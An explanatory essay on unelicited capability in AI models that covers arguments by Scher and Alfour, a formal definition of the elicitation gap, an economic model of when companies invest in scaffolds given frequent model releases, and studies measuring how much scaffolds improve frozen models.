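# Unelicited AI capability and the pace of model releases

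## What the claim says and what counts as unelicited capability

An AI model's performance depends not only on the network itself but also on how requests are worded, which tools engineers connect to it, how much computing power it may spend on each answer, and any extra training it gets. Researchers call getting better performance out of an existing model "elicitation". Unelicited capability is what a model could do after more elicitation but does not do yet. People disagree about how much of it current models have, which matters because companies and governments judge what is safe to release partly by measuring what models do today.

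Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, argued in a forum post online by 20 June 2026 that nobody can put an upper bound on what today's models could do given reasonable elicitation, because developers replace each model before anyone has worked on it for long. His test case is the claim that today's best AI systems could automate 95% of current AI research and development (R&D) tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years with a tenth of the compute used for their pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a network learns from huge amounts of data). He expects most people concerned with catastrophic risk from AI to think this claim is false, even those who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, but he sees no way for them to show that it is.

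The obvious way to find a model's unelicited capability would be to spend years on it, trying many methods on many tasks. Scher gives two reasons why hardly anyone does this. The first is that models are replaced quickly. By his estimate, developers keep a base model (the network as pretraining leaves it) for a little under a year and a flagship product built on it for a few months, so a team that spends those months getting more out of the current model will soon find a better or cheaper one on sale. The second is that the tasks keep changing. In 2023 and 2024 developers wanted good chatbots, and in 2025 and 2026 they have mostly wanted agents that write software, so someone who had learned by the end of 2024 how to get the most out of a model in conversation then faced a different task.

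The release figures behind the first reason are rough. He got two of them from ChatGPT. One is that Chinese companies, which publish more about their training, produce a new flagship base model every eight months on average. The other is that OpenAI releases a new best model about every three and a half months. The argument doesn't depend on either being exact, because a base model that lasted two years would still fall well short of the four years in the test statement.

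The claim that nobody can bound unelicited capability does not imply that there is a lot of it. Scher does go further at one point, calling it plausible that current systems could automate almost all of current AI research and a large share of other cognitive labour. But there he assumes thousands of independent efforts over several years, which is far more work than one strong team would do. A reply under the post disputed the claim of ignorance, arguing that extrapolating trends could, with some effort, give a pretty good sense of the answer, and that less direct evidence already gives some idea. The two positions are closer than they look, since an extrapolation can make the test statement improbable without refuting it.

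According to the same reply, automating 95% of R&D tasks has no settled meaning and may already be true on some readings. Epoch AI writes in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* that full automation of AI research is so hard to measure that forecasters have fallen back on proxies such as compute, data and energy. Even an agreed list of tasks might not settle much. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, commenting on a chart of automation inside the AI company Anthropic, expects people to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify and to keep the work in between, which is hard to write down but still essential. If he is right, a laboratory could automate 95% of its tasks and still be limited by how fast its staff work, so the test statement could be true but matter less than it seems to.

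Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company, made a related argument in 2025, aimed at safety policy. He starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Most of its known abilities were discovered after its release, through better prompting, better software built around the model and study of its internals. He argues that because developers are racing, they put their effort into building new models rather than understanding the ones they have, so the newest models have abilities that nobody has found yet. Much safety policy is based on the assumption that no such abilities exist. For example, a company may promise to stop and add protections once tests show that a model has reached a "red line", meaning some dangerous ability. If the tests register only what evaluators manage to draw out, the model may have passed that line long before. Alfour thinks people habitually treat unknowns as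 if they were zero, which leads them to consistently underestimate what models can do. He also warns that anyone who tried to measure the undiscovered abilities would be inventing ways to make models more capable.

The argument is weakest when it generalizes from GPT-3 to current models. Developers have since built many of the tricks discovered on GPT-3 into routine training, so much of that elicitation is already done when a new model is released. Commenters immediately disputed how much unelicited capability remains, and one did not count enormous spending on each answer as elicitation.

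Unelicited capability matters most for proposals to halt AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, calls for governments to halt dangerous advances in capability while people keep access to current, safe applications. If nobody can say what current models would do after four more years of work, it is also hard to say which are safe to leave in use.

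### The layers of a coding agent

A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report and should return a repaired program. It is built around a base model, which pretraining has made good at continuing text, including code. Given only a bug report, the base model might just write a second one. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, makes it attempt a repair. Engineers might first fine-tune the model on examples of good repairs, adjusting it until its output resembles them. Then they might use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to fix thousands of bugs, a computer runs each program's tests, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to repairs that passed.

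The model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, makes it an agent. The scaffold puts the bug report and some instructions into the prompt, runs the commands that the model writes and feeds back the results. It also stores notes when a job involves more text than the model can take in at once, and runs the tests before delivering any work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a scaffold.

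Elicitation is any work on these layers that leaves the base model's pretraining unchanged. An engineer can reword the instructions, let the agent make ten attempts and keep the best, give it a debugger, or run another round of reinforcement learning on the kind of bug it keeps missing. Scher also counts activation steering, in which researchers alter the signals inside a network while it runs, and methods nobody has invented yet. He regards more computation per answer as a small part of elicitation, though people sometimes take the word to mean only that. He suspects that much remains to be found, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became available to the public only in late 2024.

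### Why the figure needs a budget

An estimate of a base model's unelicited capability is meaningless unless it states how much work would go into eliciting it. Suppose the coding agent now fixes 40 of 100 test bugs (the numbers here are invented). An engineer with a free afternoon may get it to 43 by rewriting the prompt. A team with three months and money for reinforcement learning may get it to 60. Thousands of people working for four years might get it to 85, or they might get stuck at 65. The base model's unelicited capability would then be 3 points for the engineer's afternoon of work and 20 points for the team's three months.

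For a base model M, a set of tasks T and a budget B of labour, compute and calendar time, the definition is

U(M, T, B) = P(M, T, B) − P(M, T, 0)

where P(M, T, B) is the performance that the best use of the budget would reach, and P(M, T, 0) is performance with the post-training and scaffold that exist now. U is zero when the budget is zero, and it never falls as the budget grows, because a team can always leave money unspent. The elicitation gap is the size of U. One can state it in benchmark points, as above, or convert it into the extra training compute that would have bought the same improvement, or into months of normal progress.

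The formula also shows why Scher finds no upper bound. A team can observe only what it achieved with a budget, not the best possible use of that budget, so its result is a lower bound on P. A better result raises that bound, but a failure shows only that the team, using its methods, got no further.

The definition is useful only if the budget is limited. With unlimited compute, an agent could generate random programs until one passed the tests, so even the worst model would count as having the unelicited capability to do any task with a reliable checker. Unlimited further training would also let a team overwrite most of what the model learned in pretraining. Capping the budget at one tenth of pretraining compute prevents both problems. The cap is modest by some standards, since xAI apparently spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it. The test statement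 doesn't specify whether the compute used to run the finished system counts toward the cap. This matters because an automated researcher that costs a hundred times a human salary would satisfy some readings of "automate" but be of little use.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the time horizon of well-elicited public models, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. For large software tasks with easily checked results, the estimate as of 1 March 2026 was somewhere between a month and several years. The estimate is for an AI that can spend on computation and experiments roughly what a human would cost for the same work.

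Without that last condition, the number means something different. A commenter on the forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that once spending has no limit, the right comparison is with an endless supply of people who each work on the project for only a set number of hours. Such a group could finish many big, easily checked projects without any member understanding much of the whole. If a model completes a long task that way, it is weak evidence that the model can do anything that takes sustained understanding.

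A budget stated in money also needs a date, because the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls quickly. Cottier (2025), in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the 9-fold rate, a result that costs $9,000 this year costs $1,000 next year. But this range covers reaching a score with any model, and newer models presumably account for a good part of the fall, so it does not measure how quickly an old model's unelicited capability can be drawn out.

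Newer models also complicate the budget. A team could improve an old model a good deal by fine-tuning it on a newer one's answers, but some of that improvement would come from the newer model's capability. That option would not exist in a stall, a period in which no better base models appear, so estimates meant for a stall should exclude this kind of fine-tuning.

### Other things called an overhang

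Alfour and many others call the reserve an "overhang", but some people use the word for slow adoption. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) is about the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer, among subscribers to its $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries used three times as much as people in the lagging ones. Even among active users of the paid Enterprise version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning.

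All these figures compare users with other users. An employee who uses 15 times as much reasoning is still using the current ChatGPT, so the ratio doesn't show what the underlying model could do after another year of engineering. OpenAI concedes in a note that its measure does not capture the most the tools can do. It is also a doubtful measure of benefit. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German news site heise online objected that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as if it were productivity and would itself be the main beneficiary of heavier use.

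The meaning shifted even within OpenAI. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published three days before the report, describes the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people capture from it. George Osborne, head of OpenAI's programme for governments, announced the report on 21 January in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), where he described a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Osborne's definition compares users with each other, so there would be no overhang if everyone used AI equally badly.

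Ethan Mollick's essay *The Overhang* (18 September 2026) is also about how people use models. Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. He had not known that the model could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program. In 45 minutes it built an animated scene in Blender, wrote a script, added voices and music, and delivered a film. This hardly counts as unelicited capability by the definition above, since it took one request to a product already on sale. But Mollick discovered the capability by accident, which is a reason to be cautious about lists of what a model can do.

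A harder case appears in Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a Wall Street Journal columnist. Users of Claude Code had found a way to make it produce finished programs without human intervention, and Mollick called this a capability overhang too. The ability was unelicited until somebody invented the method, and no course could have taught it before then. Once the method was public, people who had not picked it up were late adopters, whom training courses or better advertising could reach.

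People also speak of an overhang of computing power. If chip factories kept running during a ban on large training runs, unused chips would pile up, and a developer could use them all to train one much bigger model as soon as the ban ended. This overhang would exist even if current models had no unelicited capability. But it matters here because idle chips could also be used for reinforcement learning or longer runs on old models, which would enlarge the budget for eliciting capability.

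### Where the argument could fail

The argument that frequent model releases create a danger has several steps, each of which can fail separately. The first is that developers have less incentive to invest in each model when model turnover, the rate at which new models replace the ones people build on, is high. How much less they invest depends on how much of their work carries over to the next model. A prompt tuned to one model's quirks may be useless on the next, while a good tool for running tests stays useful however often the model changes.

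The claim also requires that low investment in a model leave some of its capability unelicited, which might not happen. If the first month of work elicits nearly all of a model's capability, replacing the model soon afterward leaves little undiscovered. A model with a short life may also still get a lot of work, because thousands of engineers can work on it at once.

Whether the gap grows is a separate question. Scher's argument requires only a reserve of unknown size. Alfour's point about red lines would hold even if the reserve stayed constant, although his description of a race that creates an overhang suggests that it accumulates. Any test for growth has to start by choosing a unit, because a gap that stays at 20 benchmark points shrinks when measured in months of progress if progress speeds up.

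Last, the claim requires that a stall in new models would lead developers to elicit the capability that remains in old ones. With no better model on the way, work on an old one would keep its value for longer, so developers would have more reason to do it. But whether they could do it depends on the cause of the stall. If pretraining stops producing better models, developers still have their staff and chips and can use both for elicitation. If investors lose patience, funding shrinks just when it would be most useful. A legal halt might forbid reinforcement learning along with pretraining. If it covered only new base models, anyone with a copy of an old one and the money to work on it could still try to elicit all of its remaining capability.

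## Deciding whether to improve a scaffold or wait for the next model

Suppose a company that sells a coding agent is considering adding a better test runner to the scaffold. The test runner would bring in $10,000 a month, but that income may not last, because the next model may need less help with testing and customers may want a different kind of agent in two years. This is an ordinary investment decision, and the most the company should pay depends on a few numbers.

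The monthly benefit is b. The company changes to a new model λ times a month on average, and the carry-over share, c, is the fraction of the benefit that remains after each change. The tasks go out of date at rate δ. The discount rate, r, is how much less the company values money that arrives a month later.

After one change of model the scaffold brings in bc a month, and after two changes bc². If the changes come at random, there is always some chance of losing the fraction 1 − c, so the expected benefit shrinks at rate λ(1 − c). It also shrinks at rate δ as the tasks age, and discounting lowers its present value at rate r. The benefit expected t months from now is therefore worth b·e^(−(r + δ + λ(1 − c))t) today. Adding this up over all future months gives

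V = b / (r + δ + λ(1 − c))

and the scaffold is worth building only if it costs less than V.

Suppose r is 0.01 and δ is 1/24, so that tasks last two years on average. Suppose also that a new model arrives every 3.5 months, Scher's figure for OpenAI, and that 30% of the benefit survives each change. Then λ(1 − c) is 0.2, the denominator is about 0.25, and V is about $40,000. If no new models arrive, λ(1 − c) is zero and V is about $194,000. A $100,000 test runner, like any project that costs between $40,000 and $194,000, is therefore worth building only if new models stop arriving.

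The result depends heavily on c. If 80% of the benefit survives each change, V is about $92,000 with new models arriving and remains $194,000 without them. A stall in releases then roughly doubles the scaffold's value, compared with an almost fivefold increase under the earlier value of c.

Assuming that models arrive at random is a simplification, but it doesn't introduce much error on average. If models came exactly every 3.5 months, a scaffold finished just after a release would be worth $43,000, while one finished the day before a release would be worth only $13,000. A team that knows a release is close should therefore usually wait.

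The $194,000 figure also depends on the stall being permanent and everybody knowing it. If releases resumed at their old pace after one year, the scaffold would be worth about $111,000, and if they resumed after two years, about $149,000. A short pause would therefore make some of the postponed projects worthwhile, but not the most expensive ones.

### How often new models arrive

OpenAI has recently released models more often than every 3.5 months. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The gaps average 65 days, or 2.1 months, even without counting GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February. At that pace, the test runner is worth about $26,000. If the company is willing to change supplier, other developers' releases count too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the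 stronger Claude Fable 5 in June.

In the newsletter article *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven developers together. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. However, the λ in the formula has to be the rate at which a particular company switches models. No company switches every eight days, and many of those releases were not better than the model a company already had. If companies did switch that often, V would be less than $4,000 and hardly anyone would build scaffolds.

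Good data on switching between models exists for one part of the market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line of code. Measured from the fourth week after launch, a frontier version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share.

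Part of that loss could come from growth in applications that use other models, rather than from applications switching models. So Zhang and colleagues also examined model use within 277 applications. In coding applications, a version's share of the work fell at a rate that implies an average stay of about 10 weeks. The data show only each application's ten most used versions, and allowing for versions that had dropped out of that group raises the estimate to about 20 weeks. Scher's 3.5 months, or 15 weeks, lies between the two.

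OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. Large companies with carefully tested systems switch more slowly, but they eventually have to, because developers stop serving a model version after a median of 16 months. This table shows the value of the same $10,000-a-month scaffold at several rates of turnover.

| Source of the interval | Months between changes | Value if 30% survives | Value if 80% survives |
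|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main releases, August 2025 to April 2026 | 2.1 | $26,000 | $68,000 |
| Coding applications, shorter estimate | 2.35 | $29,000 | $73,000 |
| Scher's figure | 3.5 | $40,000 | $92,000 |
| Coding applications, longer estimate | 4.7 | $50,000 | $106,000 |
| New base models from Chinese companies | 8 | $72,000 | $130,000 |
| Changing only when the old version shuts down | 16 | $105,000 | $156,000 |
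| No new models | none | $194,000 | $194,000 |

A shorter interval between releases should usually come with a higher c, because more frequent releases usually bring smaller improvements, which make less of a scaffold redundant. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, a gain spread over four releases. If one large step every 3.5 months, which preserves 30% of a scaffold's benefit, is replaced by two smaller steps that each preserve 55%, the scaffold is worth $32,000. Halving the interval while keeping c at 0.3 would give $22,000, which overstates the loss from faster releases.

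### How much of a scaffold survives

Nobody seems to have measured c directly, but there is some indirect evidence. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 35 techniques from ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference. Each technique added specially built software or training to a language model. For each one, the researchers had an AI model write a single prompt based on the original paper, then ran that prompt on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without tools or second attempts. The prompts beat 13 of the techniques outright, had mixed results against 9, and did not beat the other 13.

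The results depended a good deal on what each technique did. The prompt beat all three techniques that generated many candidate answers and picked the best, and five of the nine that split a problem into explicit reasoning steps. It beat only one of the eight that supplied facts about the project, such as which parts of a program depend on which. It also failed to beat most of the techniques with specialised procedures for one domain. This makes sense because a better model can do more of its own planning but still can't know the contents of files it hasn't been shown.

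These results don't estimate c, which depends on how much an old technique would add to a new model. Salsabil and colleagues compared the old technique on an old model with a bare prompt on a new one. A technique that lost might still improve the new model, and some that won might have done so because they used tools that the new model was not allowed to use.

Eight of the techniques used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, and Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the comparison also spans six changes of model at one every 3.5 months. The prompt beat two of the eight techniques, had mixed results against two and lost to four. Even if only 30% of a technique's benefit survived all six changes, c would be about 0.82 for each change. With c at 0.3, less than 0.1% would survive. So 0.3 looks too low for most scaffolds, though it may be right for the parts that exist only to work around one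 model's weaknesses.

People who build coding agents draw a similar distinction. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one of them expects context management (deciding what text the model sees) and fast checking of results to outlast the next release, and expects shallower scaffolding to disappear. Old rules that compensated for a weak model may even hold back a stronger one. When they do, c is effectively negative until someone pays to remove them.

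The companies that train models may keep much more of the value of elicitation work, because they can reuse the methods, data and infrastructure from one model when they train the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version's value falls at a rate of 3.2 a year relative to the market, while the capability a developer carries into later versions loses value at only 0.5 to 0.7 a year. If elicitation work lasts as well as that broader capability, a project that brings in $10,000 a month is worth between $146,000 and $194,000 to the developer, close to what it would be worth if new models stopped arriving. The comparison is loose, because the estimate is based on how fast a developer's lead over its rivals closes, not on how long particular methods stay useful. Still, it is a serious reason to doubt that frequent releases discourage elicitation inside the leading laboratories, though they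 are more likely to discourage work that is useful for only one model.

### Older work on waiting for better technology

Economists were writing about this kind of waiting long before language models. In *On technological expectations* (1983), first published in 1976, Nathan Rosenberg argued that expectations of further innovation strongly influence when firms adopt a new technology. A firm may be sensible to refuse a profitable new machine if a better one is on the way. Rosenberg did not prove his claim, but later work supports it. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) studied printed circuit board manufacturers choosing whether to adopt a new production process, and found that uncertainty about further progress made them less willing to adopt the version on sale.

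*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) presents a mathematical model in which a firm knows what the current technology is worth but not when a better version will arrive. According to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), Balcer and Lippman prove that the announcement of a new discovery can lead the firm to delay adopting technology it could already buy.

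Later models treat the chance to adopt as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that uses the option now can't use it later on better terms. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) assumes that adoption is irreversible, that technology never gets worse, and that the timing and size of improvements are uncertain. It shows that a firm that can adopt only once should wait until the technology's value exceeds its cost by some margin. According to Hoppe, later work found that this also holds when the firm can switch a limited number of times.

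The formula for V includes only the lower bar, so a scaffold that passes it may still be worth postponing. Suppose the test runner costs $30,000 today and is worth $40,000, for a gain of $10,000, but the next model will write most of the code and cut the cost to $15,000. If the company can do the project only once, waiting for that model gives an expected gain of about $19,000 after allowing for the delay. But if neither the cost nor the benefit will improve, and nobody can predict the next release, waiting gains nothing. A company that can rebuild its scaffold cheaply also has less reason to wait than one buying something expensive to replace, such as a steel furnace.

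Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies option theory to companies adopting AI. A company can install a full system now, run a small pilot or wait. The choice depends mainly on the share of future AI progress that an installed system can absorb without a costly rebuild. This share resembles c, although c measures how much of the scaffold's own benefit is left. In one example, where expected progress is 80%, a full system that absorbs a fifth of that progress loses money, and the pilot is the best choice. If the system absorbs four fifths, the company should install it at once. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning also applies to elicitation. Rapid progress can make large commitments to one model less attractive and small experiments more attractive, provided that people learn things from the experiments that they can use on the next model. A developer that reasons this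 way would run many small experiments on each model and rarely pursue one idea for years.

All this assumes that companies know how fast new technology is arriving. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015) instead lets the rate rise or fall when nothing new has appeared for some time, and finds that this significantly changes the best time to invest. This matters because nobody would announce a stall that had technical causes, so developers would have to infer it from the wait. If they initially put a 5% chance on the latest model being the last, and the average gap between releases is 3.5 months, they should raise that chance to 28% after seven months without a release and to 62% after a year. The test runner would by then be worth about $135,000 to them. A legal halt that people expected to last would raise the test runner's value on the day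 the halt was announced.

### When to postpone a computation

The best-known calculation of this sort is half a joke. In December 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should go to the beach before buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that takes N months on today's machine takes N·2^(−s/18) months on one bought s months from now, so it finishes after

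s + N·2^(−s/18)

months. Waiting adds to the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, (18/ln 2)·ln(N·ln 2/18). This is positive only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Anyone with a shorter job should start now. Someone with a job of 41 months should wait a year, buy the faster computer and finish about three months ahead of a colleague who started immediately.

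This proof assumes that the astronomer buys one computer and can't upgrade halfway, that partial results are worth nothing, that nobody learns anything useful by starting early, and that computers keep improving on schedule. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, uses the same growth rate but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

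For work that consists of running AI models, the same calculation gives a threshold of just under 10 months instead of 26, because Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year. If a job would take four years on a fixed monthly budget with today's models, the best plan is to wait about 15 months and then finish it in another 10. This applies only to people who don't care which model produces the result. Most customers don't care, which helps explain why so few would pay for four years of work on one model.

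If model releases stalled, people who had postponed long jobs would have much less to gain by waiting longer. The 71% fall in price comes from new models, and sellers mostly leave the prices of existing ones alone, though faster chips might still make old models cheaper to run.

### Users, costs and rivals

Popular products have a much larger b. If the test runner brought in $1 million a month, it would be worth $4 million with new models arriving and $19.4 million without them. Even with new models arriving, the company would build anything that cost less than $4 million, which probably covers most of its engineers' ideas. Growth in users also raises a scaffold's value, especially in a stall, because the scaffold lasts long enough to reach the later users. If use of the original $10,000-a-month scaffold grew by 2% a month, its value would rise only from $40,000 to $43,000 with new models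 arriving, but from $194,000 to $316,000 without them.

AI has also made scaffolds cheaper to write, and automated search can now find some improvements without an engineer. In the original example, a fivefold fall in costs would make every project that used to cost between $40,000 and $194,000 worthwhile immediately. More ambitious projects, which used to cost up to about $970,000, would then become worthwhile only in a stall. Whether cheaper engineering shrinks the reserve of capability therefore depends on how much those more ambitious projects would achieve.

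Competition can justify building a scaffold early even when it will soon be obsolete. If being first won the company another $50,000 in contracts that outlasted the scaffold, it could reasonably spend up to $90,000 on the scaffold when a new model is due every few months. In Tewari's calculation, too, installing a system now is easier to justify when entering the market late has a cost.

Theory doesn't settle whether rivalry speeds up adoption overall. Hoppe describes a model by Fudenberg and Tirole in which two firms watch each other while the cost of adoption falls. Each tries to move slightly before the other, which brings the first adoption forward until being first is no better than being second. In other models she surveys, each firm may instead prefer the other to go first if development is expensive or if everyone can see whether the first firm's gamble paid off. She also reviews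 a study of 50 markets in which almost half the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average.

Many scaffolds are easy to copy. Once users of Claude Code had worked out how to make it finish programs unattended, anyone could use the method. Easy copying reduces the inventor's reward, so companies may skip work that would have been profitable for the industry as a whole. But it also lets one unpaid enthusiast elicit a capability for everyone.

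### What the formula leaves out

V is an amount of money, so it does not measure the elicitation gap, which is a difference in performance. A stall would make projects costing between $40,000 and $194,000 worthwhile, but the calculation does not show how many such projects there are or what they would achieve. It would be the same for a company with 200 projects that would each let its agent fix a few more bugs as for a company with three that all turn out to fix the same bugs.

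Also, b does not measure the abilities that matter most for safety. Customers pay for reliable invoices and working websites, but they may pay nothing for a scaffold that makes a model better at designing pathogens. A company might therefore leave that ability unelicited even if new models stopped arriving. A government or a criminal group might want the ability enough to build the scaffold itself.

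The formula also assumes that developers weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way. Some engineers improve an old model because they enjoy it, and some companies switch to each new release when they would earn more by improving what they have. Finding out whether developers actually hold back requires evidence about their behaviour, which the formula doesn't provide.

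## Measuring what a better scaffold gets out of an unchanged model

The formula for V assigns a value to a scaffold, but finding out how much the scaffold improves performance requires running it. The basic experiment runs one model, with its weights (the numbers set during training) frozen, on the same tasks in an old scaffold and a new one. Any difference in score comes from the scaffold or from chance.

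To do this properly for the coding agent, an engineer would divide the test bugs into three groups. She would read the agent's failures on the first group and edit the scaffold to prevent them, use the second group to choose between versions, and run only the chosen version on the third. Without the third group, she couldn't tell whether the scaffold makes the agent better at fixing bugs or only contains hints about these particular bugs. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so she should repeat each task several times. She should also report how much compute each run used, because an agent that makes six attempts and keeps the best one will usually score higher even if nothing else about it has improved.

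The measured gain is a lower bound on the model's unelicited capability at the budget spent, apart from any error due to luck.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on a programming benchmark may be worth more or less than ten points on a maths benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and scores p* with the new scaffold. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model of the same family that scores p* without the scaffold. Then

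compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold in which the model writes a program, tests it, comments on what went wrong and branches into several new attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with only a few solved examples in its prompt. Common estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so LATS raised the score on these problems more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. But LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem, because it explores five continuations at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each one.

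Davidson and colleagues analyzed published results for 14 methods, some of which involve further training, and ran no new experiments. Matching the improvement from most of these methods by scaling up training would take more than five times the training compute, and for some it would take more than twenty times. Where a method needed extra training, this typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. The computation per answer often stayed the same but sometimes rose a hundredfold.

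The individual figures are rough, partly because they depend on how well the comparison models were trained. On some maths problems, asking the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model to reason step by step improved its score more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which gives a gain of about 9. This is an overestimate, because the larger version was trained on too little data for its size, and a well-trained model using the same compute would have scored higher. Newer models gave much lower figures. The ratio also becomes very large on any benchmark where extra training compute barely helps. For one combination of methods on a maths benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million.

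For most agents, C′ doesn't exist, because a bare model can't run a command or open a file however much compute went into training it. The gains from several methods also can't simply be multiplied, because two methods worth a factor of five each may correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since four years of elicitation would presumably combine dozens of methods.

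### Comparing scaffolds across many models

Researchers can avoid the problem of bare models by comparing one agent scaffold with another. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, August 2026) does this with results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publicly lists both accuracy and cost. The paper covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on benchmarks for programming, web browsing, scientific work and other tasks. Each model typically has results from both a general-purpose scaffold and a specialist one built for the benchmark.

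They first converted each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), because the last few points on a benchmark tend to be the hardest. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. They then fitted a regression that predicted the converted score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the model's identity improved the prediction, but adding the scaffold's identity instead improved it more. If the regression had left out the benchmark, a scaffold used only on an easy benchmark would have looked better than it was.

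How much of the variation models and scaffolds each explain depends on how varied the sample is, so this result doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. All 18 models were frontier models when they came out. If the leaderboard had included GPT-3, the choice of model would surely have explained much more. One poor scaffold shared by many models can also make scaffolds look important.

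In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold a year, so they equate a hundredfold saving with roughly two years of progress. The same saving would equal 3.7 years at the 71% annual fall that Zhang, Zhang and Xu found on OpenRouter, and about eight months at the top of Cottier's range. An agent that does the same work for less may be no better at harder work. Telling whether a scaffold makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do or lets it do new ones takes a different kind of test.

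The same scaffold often affected different models differently. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialist scaffold that lets the model debug its own programs made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. But on GAIA, a test for general assistants, a specialist research scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same relative ranking when both switched scaffolds. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside that scaffold and adjust the two together. If so, comparing Claude Code with another scaffold partly measures the effect of training.

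They give three main caveats. First, they compared specialist scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, and the specialist scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Second, specialist scaffolds may work well only on the benchmarks they were built for. Third, the data covers too short a period to show how fast scaffolds have improved or how much further they could improve. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the choice of scaffold matters, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent years improving the best one.

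### Searching for scaffolds automatically

A leaderboard contains only scaffolds that somebody has already built. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to write new ones. The system starts with a folder of existing scaffolds, their scores and complete logs of their runs. A coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, looks through the folder, works out why tasks may have failed and writes a new scaffold. If the scaffold runs, the system tries it on practice tasks with the target model, whose weights never change. It then adds the code, score and logs to the folder, and the agent begins another round. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

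The agent's access to the logs was essential. In a text classification experiment, the best scaffold reached 56.7% on the practice tasks when the agent could read everything, but 41.3% when it could read only code and scores. Giving it summaries of the logs didn't help, probably because they left out the details that explained a failure.

One search used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, and its first six versions all did worse than the scaffold it started from. After two failures, the agent noticed that both versions contained new instructions to clean up files, which had led the target model to delete files it still needed. On the seventh attempt, the agent kept the existing scaffold unchanged and added about 80 lines of code that list the available files, programming languages and memory before the model's first turn, which saves the model two to four turns of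 looking around. The new scaffold did better than its predecessor on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that needed specialised software. An engineer could have thought of this improvement, but apparently the people who had tuned the earlier scaffold for this benchmark hadn't.

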